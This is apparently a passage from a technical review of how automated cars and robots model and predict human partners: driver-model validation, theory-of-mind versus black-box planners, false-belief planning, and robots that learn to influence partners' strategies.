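*In the driver's mind* (2024) describes an experiment in which drivers decided whether to overtake a slow vehicle while an automated one approached in the opposite lane. Drivers often pulled into that lane to judge the gap. If they returned behind the slow vehicle, the researchers recorded the gap as rejected and timed the decision to the moment they began to go back. That makes sense for a study of gap judgments, but it groups drivers who pulled out only to look with drivers who pulled out to overtake and then decided against it. An oncoming car would need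 to tell the two apart, or at least know how common the second kind is.

Drivers typically accelerated once they had decided to overtake. They generally didn't accelerate while they were still assessing the gap, because the slow vehicle was just ahead, so the researchers took acceleration above 3 metres per second squared to mean that they had decided to go. For an oncoming car, that acceleration would be better evidence of a decision to overtake than the driver crossing the centre line.

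*Are you sure?* (2024) studied people turning left across the path of an oncoming car. They were more likely to go when the car was further away, whether in time or in distance. A car that slows down to let someone turn may therefore both encourage and discourage the turn, because it takes longer to arrive but keeps getting closer. People also took longer to decide when the gap was large, whether they went or waited, so a car that has made room shouldn't treat a short delay as a refusal.

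### How well the driver model matches drivers

The best-reply planner depends on the driver's reward function, so one way to test it is to see whether that function reproduces real driving. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, did this with drone recordings of German motorways. They rebuilt the driver model from Sadigh and colleagues' 2018 paper and tried to fit it to 5,581 lane changes to the left. They left out changes to the right because German drivers often make them just to obey the keep-right rule, which the model doesn't include.

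The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of the lane changes. For each of the other 3,279, it produced a simulated driver with weights learned from that lane change. Siebinga and colleagues then put each simulated driver in the same situation, where the real driver had changed lanes safely, and gave it perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go.

| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
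|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

Even the simulated drivers that changed lanes left little room. When they crossed, their average closing rate would have led to a collision with the vehicle ahead in about two seconds if neither vehicle changed speed, compared with about five seconds for the human drivers.

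Many of the collisions happened because the model wrongly inferred what drivers care about. It puts a zone of fixed size around every car and penalizes drivers for entering it. Real drivers often pass through that zone when they change lanes, and the model can fit this behavior only by assuming that the driver puts little weight on avoiding collisions. A simulated driver with that low weight gains nothing by changing lanes, so it stays in its lane and runs into the vehicle in front. The robot arm that couldn't represent height above a table misinterpreted people's pushes in a similar way.

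The model also looked only a fifth of a second ahead. A person may join a slow, crowded lane because it will let them pass a truck further up the road, but that benefit doesn't appear within a fifth of a second.

I think these results are strong evidence against this set of features and weaker evidence against best-reply planning in general. Siebinga and colleagues list two limitations: they used only one lane change per simulated driver, and the planning period was short. They expect more data to help only slightly, because the features were the main problem, and suggest replacing distance with time to collision. They tested people who were changing lanes, not people responding to a car that merges in front of them, so they didn't test the assumption that drivers foresee the other car's plan.

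The harm a wrong prediction does depends on the car that uses it. If the model overestimates how aggressive drivers are, the car may be too timid. If it wrongly predicts that a driver will stay in their lane, the car may accelerate into the space that driver is about to enter.

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) tested the whole controller with people. They argue that researchers usually judge such cars by collisions and efficiency and neglect the other driver's experience. Their framework covers how safe people feel, how they perceive the car, how much effort the encounter takes, and how well the car performs.

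Twenty people drove in pairs in virtual reality. One vehicle was on a single-lane highway and the other joined from a ramp. Participants thought they were always driving with each other, but in half the trials the other vehicle was an automated car using an adapted version of Sadigh and colleagues' controller.

The controller did fairly well by the usual measures. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 between human drivers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But people looked at the automated car for significantly longer, which the researchers interpret as extra mental work, and they reported feeling safe less often at the end of the merge.

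Each vehicle had its own colour, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that vehicles of different colours behaved differently. One said that a green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Another described abrupt speed changes. These comments cast doubt on the assumption, built into some planners, that drivers can foresee what the automated car will do.

The experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from that assumption. The researchers had to retune the controller for a more realistic car, and some participants mentioned jerky acceleration and skidding, which could also have confused them. There were no mirrors, and the headsets were tiring. The question about colours may have encouraged people to remember differences. Most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology, where automated cars are a familiar subject.

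### Learning the reply from recorded traffic

A model can instead learn drivers' responses from recordings, without assuming what the drivers want. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) asks, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A conditional prediction model takes the robot car's planned path as an input, so different plans can produce different forecasts. The next section covers whether this works better than modeling drivers' reasoning.

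Conditional forecasts, which account for the car's own plan, seemed to help early on. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), a planner did better with them than with forecasts that ignored its plan, and about as well as when it had the paths the other cars actually took. Those paths aren't a perfect standard, though, because the other drivers were responding to what the recorded car did and might have responded differently to the planner's choice.

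The same gap affects learning from recorded driving. Recordings show what drivers did when someone merged, but people choose when to merge, and they tend to do it when the other driver already seems willing to let them in.

Suppose half of all drivers are willing to let a car merge and yield 99% of the time, while the rest yield 60% of the time. Human drivers can often tell the difference from a glance or a slight slowing, so 95% of recorded merges happen in front of willing drivers, and drivers yield in about 97% of them overall. A model trained on these merges without those cues learns the 97% figure and estimates that merging ahead is worth 6.8 points. But if the car merges in front of whoever is there, only 79.5% of drivers will yield, and merging ahead is worth about −13 points.

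The model wrongly treats a correlation as influence. Merging and yielding often occurred together because the other driver's willingness to yield led to both. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, distinguishes between actions chosen by a car's learned policy and actions an engineer sets by intervention, whatever the policy would have chosen. To predict what will happen if the car merges now, a planner needs to treat the merge as an intervention.

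Some forecasting methods avoid part of this problem, but the 2021 model takes in the entire plan and predicts the other driver's whole path at once. It could learn that when a merge is coming in three seconds, the other driver tends to slow down after one second. In the recordings, the slowing may have prompted the merge. The planner would expect the driver to slow before the car has given them any reason to.

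A step-by-step simulation doesn't look ahead in this way. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), the robot car follows a fixed plan, and at each step a learned model moves the surrounding cars in response to what has happened so far. Distelzweig and colleagues use a similar method, with a model that predicts each vehicle's next short movement. After every step, they replace the robot car's predicted movement with the planned one. This is closer to an intervention than to the exact conditioning they describe, because a planned merge can't change what the simulated driver did earlier. Simulation still won't remove the error in the example above, because the glance came before the simulation started and isn't in the data. The model will still overestimate the chance that drivers yield.

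The car needs to predict how other drivers will respond before it can choose a plan, but that prediction depends on the plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) deals with this by generating many slightly different plans and simulating other drivers' responses to each.

Distelzweig and colleagues use fewer simulations by assuming that drivers respond to what a car appears to be trying to do, such as merge early or wait, and hardly at all to its exact path. The car therefore picks a small set of manoeuvres from the lanes and speeds available and predicts one set of responses from other drivers to each. It then improves each manoeuvre, with a penalty for departing from the version used in the prediction, and chooses the best result.

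Before this work, according to Distelzweig and colleagues, learning to predict how other cars would respond had not helped planners on nuPlan, a widely used simulated test built from real driving logs. The strongest planners that took other cars into account assumed those cars would keep a constant velocity. The new planner set a record on nuPlan and on a related test, interPlan, with its largest gains where cars had to negotiate with each other. The other cars in these tests are simulated, so the results don't show how people would respond.

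The planner also simulates only one future for each manoeuvre. If a driver is 90% likely to yield, the simulation will show them yielding nine times out of ten, and merging ahead will then look worth 10 points, even though its average value in our example is −1. The car predicts again at each planning step, which gives it more chances to simulate the bad outcome, but an early simulation in which the driver yields could still start it on a merge it should have avoided.

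### Actions, goals and preferences

This influence mostly changes people's actions rather than their goals or preferences. A driver who brakes for a merging car usually still wants to reach the same place and likes driving fast as much as before. The best-reply planner can't represent a change in what the driver wants, because it keeps the driver's reward function fixed. Influence on a larger scale can be similar. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes routing fleets of automated cars so that human drivers choose less congested roads. Those drivers take a different road to the same destination.

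Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, model influence on goals. A person and a robot share a workspace with several places to go, and the robot's choice may lead the person to choose another. Driving researchers can learn from enormous recordings, one of them equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving, but a workshop has nothing like that. Pandya and colleagues therefore use a formula that separates the goal the person had before considering the robot from the one they end up with:

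$$P(g_{\text{after}} \mid g_R) = \sum_{g_{\text{before}}} P(g_{\text{after}} \mid g_{\text{before}}, g_R)\,P(g_{\text{before}})$$

Here *g*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's goal. The last factor is the usual belief from watching the person. The other factor is an estimate of whether they will switch, and it is higher for goals that are close to the person, far from the robot's goal and near the goal they already had.

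Suppose a robot estimates a 70% chance that a person is heading for the left-hand table and a 30% chance that they are heading for the right. If the robot goes left, someone who wanted the left table keeps that goal 40% of the time, and someone who wanted the right switches to the left 5% of the time. The probability that the person ends up at the left table is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 30%. If the robot goes right, those chances might be 95% and 60%, which puts the person at the left table about 85% of the time. If the robot is meant to leave the person's likely goal unchanged, it should go right.

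Pandya and colleagues' robot does this when the person seems to have decided. When the person seems unsure, the robot chooses for both of them, steering the person toward whichever goal gives the pair the least total distance to travel. It infers that someone is unsure when none of the listed goals explains their movements well, but the person could instead be heading for an unlisted goal or avoiding a spill on the floor. Pandya and colleagues rule out unlisted goals by assuming that the robot and the person both know all the goals. In a home or on a road, a robot using this rule could steer someone away from a goal they had already chosen.

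An influence on another driver's preferences would have to last beyond the encounter. In the study by Scarì and colleagues, all 13 participants who noticed a difference between the coloured cars said it had affected how they drove. Seven became more cautious, five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and one changed only slightly. They had probably learned what to expect from those cars and were pursuing the same preferences with better information, rather than changing how much they valued safety or getting ahead. The researchers could have tested this by making the automated cars drive like the human ones and watching whether the participants returned to their old habits.

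## What a theory of mind adds to a planner

A merging car can predict other drivers with either a best-reply model or a model trained on recorded traffic, but the more accurate model doesn't always produce the better merge.

### With and without a model of the person

*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) quotes a broad definition under which a system has a theory of mind if it predicts or explains someone's behaviour by postulating unobservable inner states that cause that behaviour. A theory-of-mind planner predicts people's actions this way. It attributes a goal or reward function, and sometimes beliefs, to the person, and uses a rule such as noisy-rational choice to turn these into predicted actions. It then chooses its own plan using these predictions.

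A black-box predictor can also tell a planner what a person is likely to do, but no part of it represents the person's goal. Alternatively, a designer can skip prediction and train a policy that chooses the robot's next action directly from the situation.

| Approach | What it learns | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | How much the person cares about each of a few things | Tries out plans and works out the person's best response to each |
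| Black-box predictor | A function from the situation and the robot's plan to the person's actions | Tries out plans and reads off the predicted response to each |
| No human model | A function from the situation to the robot's own action | Applies the function |

The assumed structure is most useful when the planner has to predict a response that nobody has recorded. Suppose a driver loses 3 points for braking. For holding their speed, they lose 7 points multiplied by the closeness of another car, from 0 (nowhere near) to 1 (a tight merge). Under noisy-rational choice with β = 1, the driver brakes 5% of the time on an empty road, 9% when the closeness is 0.1, and 98% when it is 1.

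A theory-of-mind planner that is given the form of this rule, but not the number 7, can infer the number from the small rise between 5% and 9%. It can then predict the 98% without data from a merge. In the earlier example, merging ahead was the better choice if the driver was at least 94.5% likely to yield, so this car merges ahead. A black-box predictor trained on the same distant encounters has no data on what happens at a closeness of 1. If its forecast stays near the last values in its training data, it predicts about 9%, and the car waits.

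The extrapolation is fragile, though. If the recordings had shown 8% instead of 9%, the same calculation would give 93%, and the car should merge behind. A driver who hasn't noticed the car will brake 5% of the time no matter how close the car gets.

### A simulated merge

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019, revised 2020), compares these approaches in a driving simulation. The robot car starts in the middle of three lanes, ahead of a simulated driver who is in the middle or left lane. Two trucks farther ahead block the middle and right lanes. The robot car gets the highest reward by moving left in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. If it waits for the driver to pass, it makes less progress.

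A program played the human in every experiment. In the first set, the program matched the theory-of-mind planner's assumptions exactly. It had access to the robot car's plan, looked five steps ahead and weighed distance from the other car, distance from the lane edges, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. The planner only had to learn how much weight the program gave each of these factors.

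| Method | Data it learned from |
|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Encounters in which the robot car drove near the driver at a constant velocity |
| Black box, off-policy | The same kind of encounters |
| Black box, on-policy | Encounters from the robot car's own driving, with the model refitted as they came in |
| Black box, idealized | The car's own driving, mixed with encounters in which it drove as if it already knew the driver perfectly |
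| No human model | Trial and error |

Both kinds of model were first trained on recordings of the driver alone on the road, so they learned how the driver normally drives but not how the driver responds to another car.

The theory-of-mind planner merged ahead before it had data from any encounters, and its reward rose further as it got data. The planner with the off-policy black-box model never learned to merge ahead. The black-box model's forecasts barely changed when the robot car's plan changed, so the planner did not predict that moving left would open a gap.

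The usual remedy for a model that fails in unfamiliar situations is on-policy data, which is collected while the model itself drives. A small prediction error can take the car somewhere slightly unlike its training data, where the next error is larger, and the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Training on on-policy data keeps the training data similar to the situations the car encounters.

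More rounds didn't help in the numerical example. When the car estimates a 9% chance that the driver will yield, merging ahead scores about −90 points, so the car merges behind. That produces another encounter at a closeness of 0.1, which confirms the 9% estimate. Each round therefore improves the model's predictions only for drivers whom nobody has merged in front of.

Idealized exploration broke this loop by including the missing encounters. The black box then matched the theory-of-mind planner's performance, according to Swamy and colleagues, but needed about ten times as much data. According to a caption in the same paper, this version still waited, on average, for the driver to pass, which is hard to reconcile with equal performance. The method is also impractical, because collecting data from the best plan requires already having that plan. The researchers suggest using recordings of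 people merging in front of each other instead. Such recordings have their own bias, since people tend to merge in front of drivers who look willing to let them in.

The policy with no human model needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others and never came close to their performance. It had to learn how cars move as well as how drivers respond, and the noise in its exploration made precise steering difficult. It also had no plan for the simulated driver to respond to, so the researchers had to supply one.

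The theory-of-mind planner's early success was partly luck. Solo driving can't show how much a driver minds being close to other cars, yet the planner still gave this some weight after training on it, presumably because of where the learning started. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the planner might have got stuck in the same way if it had started elsewhere and learned from data in which nobody influenced anybody else's actions.

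### Drivers who break the assumptions

Real drivers won't match any planner's assumptions exactly, so the researchers also built eight altered drivers.

| Altered driver | What is different |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Can't see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of its lane if the robot car angles slightly toward it |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead |
| Nonisotropic distance | Minds cars in its own lane more than cars alongside |
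| Bounded controls | Can turn and accelerate only half as hard |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot |
| Panicking | Has the same limited controls, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot car |

The theory-of-mind planner started out better than the black box with every altered driver, even though the black box is flexible enough to fit drivers whom the theory-of-mind formula can't describe. Given enough data from the right situations, the black box matched the planner with most of these drivers but didn't outperform it.

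This happened because the planner looked only a few steps ahead and found only the best plan near its starting point. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, so the car merged ahead. Merging was a mistake over those few steps, but it earned more reward than waiting over the whole drive.

Suppose merging ahead of this driver earns 3 points within the planning period and 10 overall, while merging behind earns 4 and 6. A planner with accurate predictions compares 3 with 4, merges behind, and earns 6 overall. A planner that overestimates how much the driver will brake might value merging ahead at 5, choose it, and earn 10 overall.

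The higher score depends on the reward that the researchers chose. Most people wouldn't want to share the road with a car that forces its way in front of an aggressive driver because it wrongly expects the driver to brake. Planning further ahead would be a safer way to get the same benefit.

Swamy and colleagues then took models trained on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. The myopic, panicking and bounded-controls drivers were slower, so the theory-of-mind car merged even more successfully than before, while the black box predicted badly in situations it hadn't been trained on. The theory-of-mind car also did better with the aggressive and obstructed-view drivers. Both models performed as well as before with the lane-prediction and blind-spot-protective drivers, who behaved much like the original.

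This result is the most relevant to people whose intentions change. When a driver turns aggressive halfway through a merge, the car faces the same problem of responding to a driver unlike the one it learned about. However, no driver in the study changed partway through an encounter.

The researchers describe their results as a few data points about hypothetical human behaviour. They expect that black-box models will usually outperform a theory of mind eventually if they get enough data of the right kind, and that in other tasks a theory of mind's errors could combine badly with a short planning period. In an earlier task, the robot car came up behind a driver to make them move over, but almost any prediction led to the right plan, so the task couldn't distinguish between the methods. Real drivers may also differ from the formula more than the altered drivers do. When Siebinga and colleagues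 fitted a similar model to motorway lane changes, more than a quarter of the simulated drivers crashed.

### Better predictions and worse plans

Better predictions don't necessarily improve the driving of more recent planners either. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave several of them the true future movements of the surrounding traffic, and their driving didn't improve. In one scene, a planner hit a pedestrian when it was given the pedestrian's exact future path, but not when it used its own inaccurate forecast. The researchers conclude that these planners make poor use of predictions. Giving the car a wider choice of sensible manoeuvres improved its driving more.

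Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, also found that more accurate forecasts didn't always lead to better driving. The forecasts' consistency from one moment to the next mattered too. In some cases, a model with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well as or better than the full-sized one.

These comparisons don't settle whether a theory of mind helps with real people, partly because the other cars in the standard interactive version of nuPlan follow a simple formula. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that assuming those cars will hold their speed predicts them better than a model trained on human driving does. A planner that understands people could therefore score worse than one that doesn't. The paper also tests its own planner, which combines learned predictions with repeated best replies, in more human-like simulated traffic.

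### What the person thinks the robot will do

A person's actions also depend on what they expect from the robot. Someone who walks in a wide arc around a robot arm may be heading for a different door, or may think the arm could swing out. A first-order model represents what the person wants or believes about the world, and a second-order model adds what the person believes about the robot.

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether people's movements reveal what they believe a robot will do. Online participants moved a dot across a grid past a virtual robot, knowing in advance whether it would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed place or chase them. The method computed how a noisy-rational person would move under each of these four beliefs and used Bayes' rule to compare the predictions with participants' actual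 moves.

It picked the right belief 45.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Most errors were mix-ups between the two robots that people could safely pass close to, or between the two that they couldn't. So the movements showed whether someone felt safe more clearly than they showed why.

Modelling these beliefs barely helped the system infer where people were going, though Brooks and Szafir had also hoped it would. In a grid with three goals in a row, people soon made their destination clear, whatever they thought of the robot.

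The method assumes that the person's belief and goal stay the same during an encounter. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) instead learns second-order models, which estimate how people predict the robot's behavior, from recorded movements, so these models don't have to specify how people reason. A robot can also use a second-order model to choose movements that show its goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that this requires an estimate of how the observer interprets the robot.

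In Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni's *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught a program a rule for sorting cards. The program estimated what the teacher thought it had learned. When the teacher seemed to be mistaken, it told them what they appeared to be teaching and named an alternative it hadn't ruled out. The 30 teachers in the analysis then chose more informative cards and rated this feedback more useful. They weren't more confident about what the program had learned, and many couldn't tell this version apart from the simpler ones. There was only weak evidence that they finished in fewer steps.

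### Planning around a false belief

A robot can sometimes predict a misunderstanding. *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) describes a person and a robot cooking pasta. While the person is next door fetching the pasta, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. When she comes back, she can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so she may salt it again.

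The planner keeps one record of what is true and another of what the person believes. She learns about an action if she is in the room when it happens, and about visible facts when she enters the room that contains them. Before each of her turns, the planner works out what she would do given her beliefs and what she would do if she knew the truth. If the two differ, her false belief matters. The robot can tell her that it added the salt, or wait until she is back to add it. It doesn't mention that it cleaned the counter, because that won't change what she does next.

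The researchers' previous planner succeeded on 18.7% of 1,536 computer-generated problems, while the new one found a plan for all of them. At least 87.5% of the problems involved a false belief, but the robot spoke in only 72.6% of the plans. That share fell to 68.1% when the robot could delay actions instead of speaking. No people took part, so the results don't show whether the planner tracks people's real beliefs correctly.

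The person in this model can have false beliefs, but she can't be unsure. She also can't notice that something is missing, so if she wrongly believes that the pasta is in the kitchen, standing in the kitchen won't correct her. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) handles uncertainty by tracking several situations that the person can't tell apart, and it plans for her to ask or for the robot to inform her.

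A goal switch is harder for this approach. The plan branches on her choices within the recipe, such as whether she adds the salt or fetches the pasta first, but it has no branch for her deciding to make rice instead. If she does, the robot is then the one with a false belief, and Favier and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs are always correct.

### Following someone who gets used to the robot

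People who meet the same robot repeatedly may walk faster and closer to it as they learn that it won't hit them. *AToM* (adaptive theory of mind; Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a predictor for this change, based on the assumption that the person has their own model of how they and the robot will move.

In that model, each walker wants to reach a known goal with little effort while staying at least a preferred distance from the other. The predictor computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of paths such that neither walker could do better by changing only their own. One path is the forecast for the person, and the other is the path the person expects the robot to take. The predictor doesn't use the robot's real plan, so it avoids an endless loop in which each plan depends on the other.

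Two numbers for each walker, top speed and preferred distance, determine the result. The predictor treats them as drifting at random:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q)$$

Here θ (theta) holds the numbers, and δ (delta) is a random change, usually small, with *Q* setting its typical size. After each step, a Kalman filter compares the predicted movement with the actual movement and corrects θ by part of the difference. If the filter first predicts 0.8 metres per second, keeps measuring 1.0 and corrects by 30% each time, its next estimates will be 0.86, 0.90 and 0.93. In practice, the size of the correction depends on the uncertainty in the filter's estimate. No simple formula links θ to the predicted paths, so the researchers use an *unscented* Kalman filter, which tries a few nearby values of θ to find out how the paths change.

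In simulations, the new method was the only one whose predictions improved over repeated meetings. In 15 rounds at a narrow doorway, a robot using it had no collisions, while a robot using an older model, which treats people as if forces push and pull them, had seven. But the simulated people changed mostly in speed and distance, the two things the new method tracks.

Ten people then shared a real doorway with the robot for 20 rounds each, without a collision. The robot reached its goal faster during stretches when a person behaved consistently. One participant always went first after the fifth round. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 and gave way after round 15. The trial did not compare the filter with another predictor, and the participants were learning too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the filter.

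### Planners built on language models

A language model can supply the guesses about people that other planners have to compute. In Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues' *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot arm built a structure from coloured pieces. Each could see only their own picture of how it should look from their side. The robot used inverse planning, with a language model in place of the planner. The model proposed what the person would do for each picture they might have, then compared those proposals with what the person had done.

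| Robot | Average steps | Trust afterwards (68.6 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with theory of mind | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Learned policy with no human model | 10.2 | 57.1 |

Only five people took part, so the small gap between the two language-model robots is weak evidence that theory of mind helps. The learned policy did much worse. Four of the five people gave up on it in frustration, so its average includes unfinished attempts. In simulation, two copies of that kind of policy succeeded every time, in five steps on average, but the policy never succeeded when paired with a language model because it had learned to work with a partner like itself.

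*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a predictor needs to infer people's goals at all. Someone at a crossing may just be following a routine, such as waiting for the green light and then walking. The method has a language model write short programs that could have produced the person's actions, then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the programs. In a grid world, it predicted people's next actions better than a network trained to imitate them, an inverse planner that used a language model, and a language model asked directly. It was about as accurate as human observers.

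The test favoured routines because the ten people whose actions the methods predicted were acting out scripts. Human observers still did better when the script had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Every method except the imitation network used a small language model, so stronger models might change the ranking.

Jung has a different objection to theory of mind as a foundation for social robots. In his view, people often establish what an action means by responding to each other. Two people who reach a doorway together may not have decided who will go first until one of them slows down, so until then there is no settled intention for a robot to infer. He recommends that robots learn to keep an interaction going and repair it when it goes wrong. He cites the 2016 work of Sadigh and colleagues as evidence that cars can handle traffic without modelling internal states.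 That work seems to support the opposite conclusion, because their planner predicts what drivers will do by attributing a reward function to them.

### A new goal or a drifting parameter

None of these experiments had a person switch goals partway through a task, but the way each method updates suggests what it would do in that case.

| Method | If the person's habits drift | If the person's goal changes |
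|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind merge planner | Keeps the old weights until someone retrains it | Replans from the new positions, but still with the old weights |
| Black-box predictor | Adapts only as far as recent movements resemble its training data | The same |
| Inference of beliefs about the robot | Assumes that the belief is fixed | Counts every move as evidence for one goal |
| False-belief planner | Tracks beliefs, not habits | Needs a new plan |
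| Doorway predictor | Corrects its estimates gradually | Misreads the change as a new speed or preferred distance |
| Language model with theory of mind | Has no estimate of habits to correct | Updates as if the goal were fixed, though the person can say that it has changed |
| Programs as models of people | Treats small deviations as noise | Adapts quickly only if one of its programs includes the change |

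The last method can repeat the fixed-goal mistake if one program explains the actions before the switch and another explains those after it. A program that contains both routines and the moment of switching would catch up much sooner, but the language model has to generate it.

The doorway predictor's mistake would be harder to spot. Suppose the woman is walking toward the door, remembers her bag and turns back. The predictor still treats going through the door as her goal, so it can account for her retreat only by estimating that she is slower or more wary of the robot. The robot goes through first, which does no harm. When she returns with her bag, the predictor still models her as more timid than she is, and the robot may try to go first again.

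A designer could avoid this by giving the robot a list of possible goals with a switching rate, and running a separate Kalman filter for each goal. A change of destination would then shift probability from one goal to another, while a change of pace would adjust the estimates within a goal's filter. The filter built by Yin and colleagues already does something similar for how directly a target moves. The drawback is that the robot would have to solve the doorway game for every goal on the list.

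A woman who stops a metre short of the door could be giving way to the robot or remembering that she left her bag behind. The robot can go through in either case, but it shouldn't revise its estimate of how wary she is until she moves again.

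## Partners who change strategy in response to the machine

People who meet the same machine repeatedly start to plan around what it did last time. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automated car that brakes to make the driver behind it slow down. The first time, the driver slows down too. If there was no visible reason to brake, the driver goes around the car the next time.

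A planner that treats every encounter as the first will keep predicting that the driver will slow down. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), using a best-reply planner like the one Sadigh and colleagues built in 2016. The car tried to slow people down on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten drove in a simulator. Each person encountered the car 36 times. By the end, the online group passed it more often than at the start, and the simulator drivers got further along the road.

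### Learning a strategy from the last encounter

Xie and colleagues' robot learns a *latent strategy*, a short list of numbers that summarises how its partner is behaving. The numbers have no labels, but for a driver they might separate "follows the car" from "overtakes it". The strategy stays the same during an encounter and can change before the next one:

$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

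Here *z*<sup>i</sup> is the partner's strategy in encounter *i*, and τ<sup>i</sup> (tau) is the robot's record of the states, actions and rewards in that encounter. The rule *f*, called the *latent dynamics*, gives the probability of each possible next strategy. The model leaves out goal switches within an encounter, such as when a driver begins to yield and then speeds up.

The robot never observes *z*, so it trains two neural networks together to estimate it. The *encoder* reads the record of one encounter and outputs a guess at the partner's next strategy. The *decoder* uses that guess and the robot's actions to predict what will happen in the next encounter and what reward the robot will get. Training adjusts both networks when the predictions are wrong, so the encoder learns to keep the information from the last encounter that helps predict the next one.

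A third network, the policy, chooses the robot's actions based on the situation and the predicted strategy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize reward across all encounters, with later ones counting for less. The robot can therefore learn to give up some reward now if that leads its partner to a strategy that lets the robot earn more later. Xie and colleagues call this method LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent.

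### The blocking game

They tested LILI on air hockey between two robot arms. The striker shoots left, middle or right. The blocker can't see where the striker is aiming. It gets 1 point for each block and 1 more if the shot was on the left. The striker aims away from the blocker's last position, using this rule:

| Last shot | Next shot if the puck ended up left of the blocker | Next shot if it ended up right of the blocker |
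|---|---|---|
| Left | Middle | Right |
| Middle | Left | Right |
| Right | Middle | Left |

If the last shot came down the middle and the blocker stopped it with its paddle slightly to the right of the puck, the next shot will go left. The encoder can infer this from the blocker's positions and rewards, which include a penalty for sideways distance from the puck. The encoder's output in effect means "left", and the policy moves the paddle there.

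The blocker could also have stopped that middle shot with its paddle slightly to the left, which would have sent the next shot right. Either block earns 1 point now, but blocking the next shot earns 2 points on the left and only 1 on the right. Both blocks are equally good for a policy trained to maximize only the current round's reward. LILI's policy can learn to keep the paddle to the right. The striker never shoots left twice in a row, so the blocker can draw at most every other shot to the left.

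LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method with no model of the partner, blocked 44%, mostly by guarding one side. LILI also drew 41% of shots to the left, while shots against a version trained only on the current round stayed evenly spread. LILI averaged a reward of 1.15 per round, compared with 1.0 for that simpler version.

The only person in the study was an expert player, who also aimed away from the last block. The simpler version stopped 29 of the player's 40 shots, and SAC stopped 18. Xie and colleagues had planned to test full LILI on people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed more often when a person's shots were imprecise. Those off-centre blocks may have been a side effect of steering the striker, since the next shot depends on which side of the paddle the puck ends up on. The human test therefore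 shows that the robot could predict a person who followed a known rule, but not that it could influence one.

LILI also performed less well with partners whose behavior depended on many past rounds. In a simulated chase, the target's next move depended on where the robot had finished in most of the recent rounds. LILI did much better than SAC when the target's move depended on the last three rounds, but only about as well when it depended on the last eleven, even though LILI's encoder received all eleven.

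### Rewarding the robot for a steady partner

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) argue in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* that a robot should sometimes get its partner to settle on one strategy before trying to do well at the task. They give the example of a volleyball dropping between two teammates. A player could try to predict a teammate who keeps changing their mind, or could step back every time so that the teammate learns to take those balls. A partner who sticks to one strategy is easier to coordinate with, because the robot needs to learn only one good response and doesn't need to model how the partner switches between strategies.

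Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), adds a stability reward to LILI:

$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-w)\,R_{\text{task}} + w\,R_{\text{stable}}, \qquad R_{\text{stable}} = -d(z^{i}, z^{i-1})$$

The distance *d* measures how much the partner's predicted strategy has changed since the last encounter. In most of the tests, the encoder sorts strategies into a few types, and *d* is 1 if the type has changed and 0 if it hasn't. The weight *w* was 0.5, but Wang and colleagues varied it in one task. The robot learned to steady its partner only when *w* was at least 0.4, and it began to neglect the task when *w* was above about 0.8.

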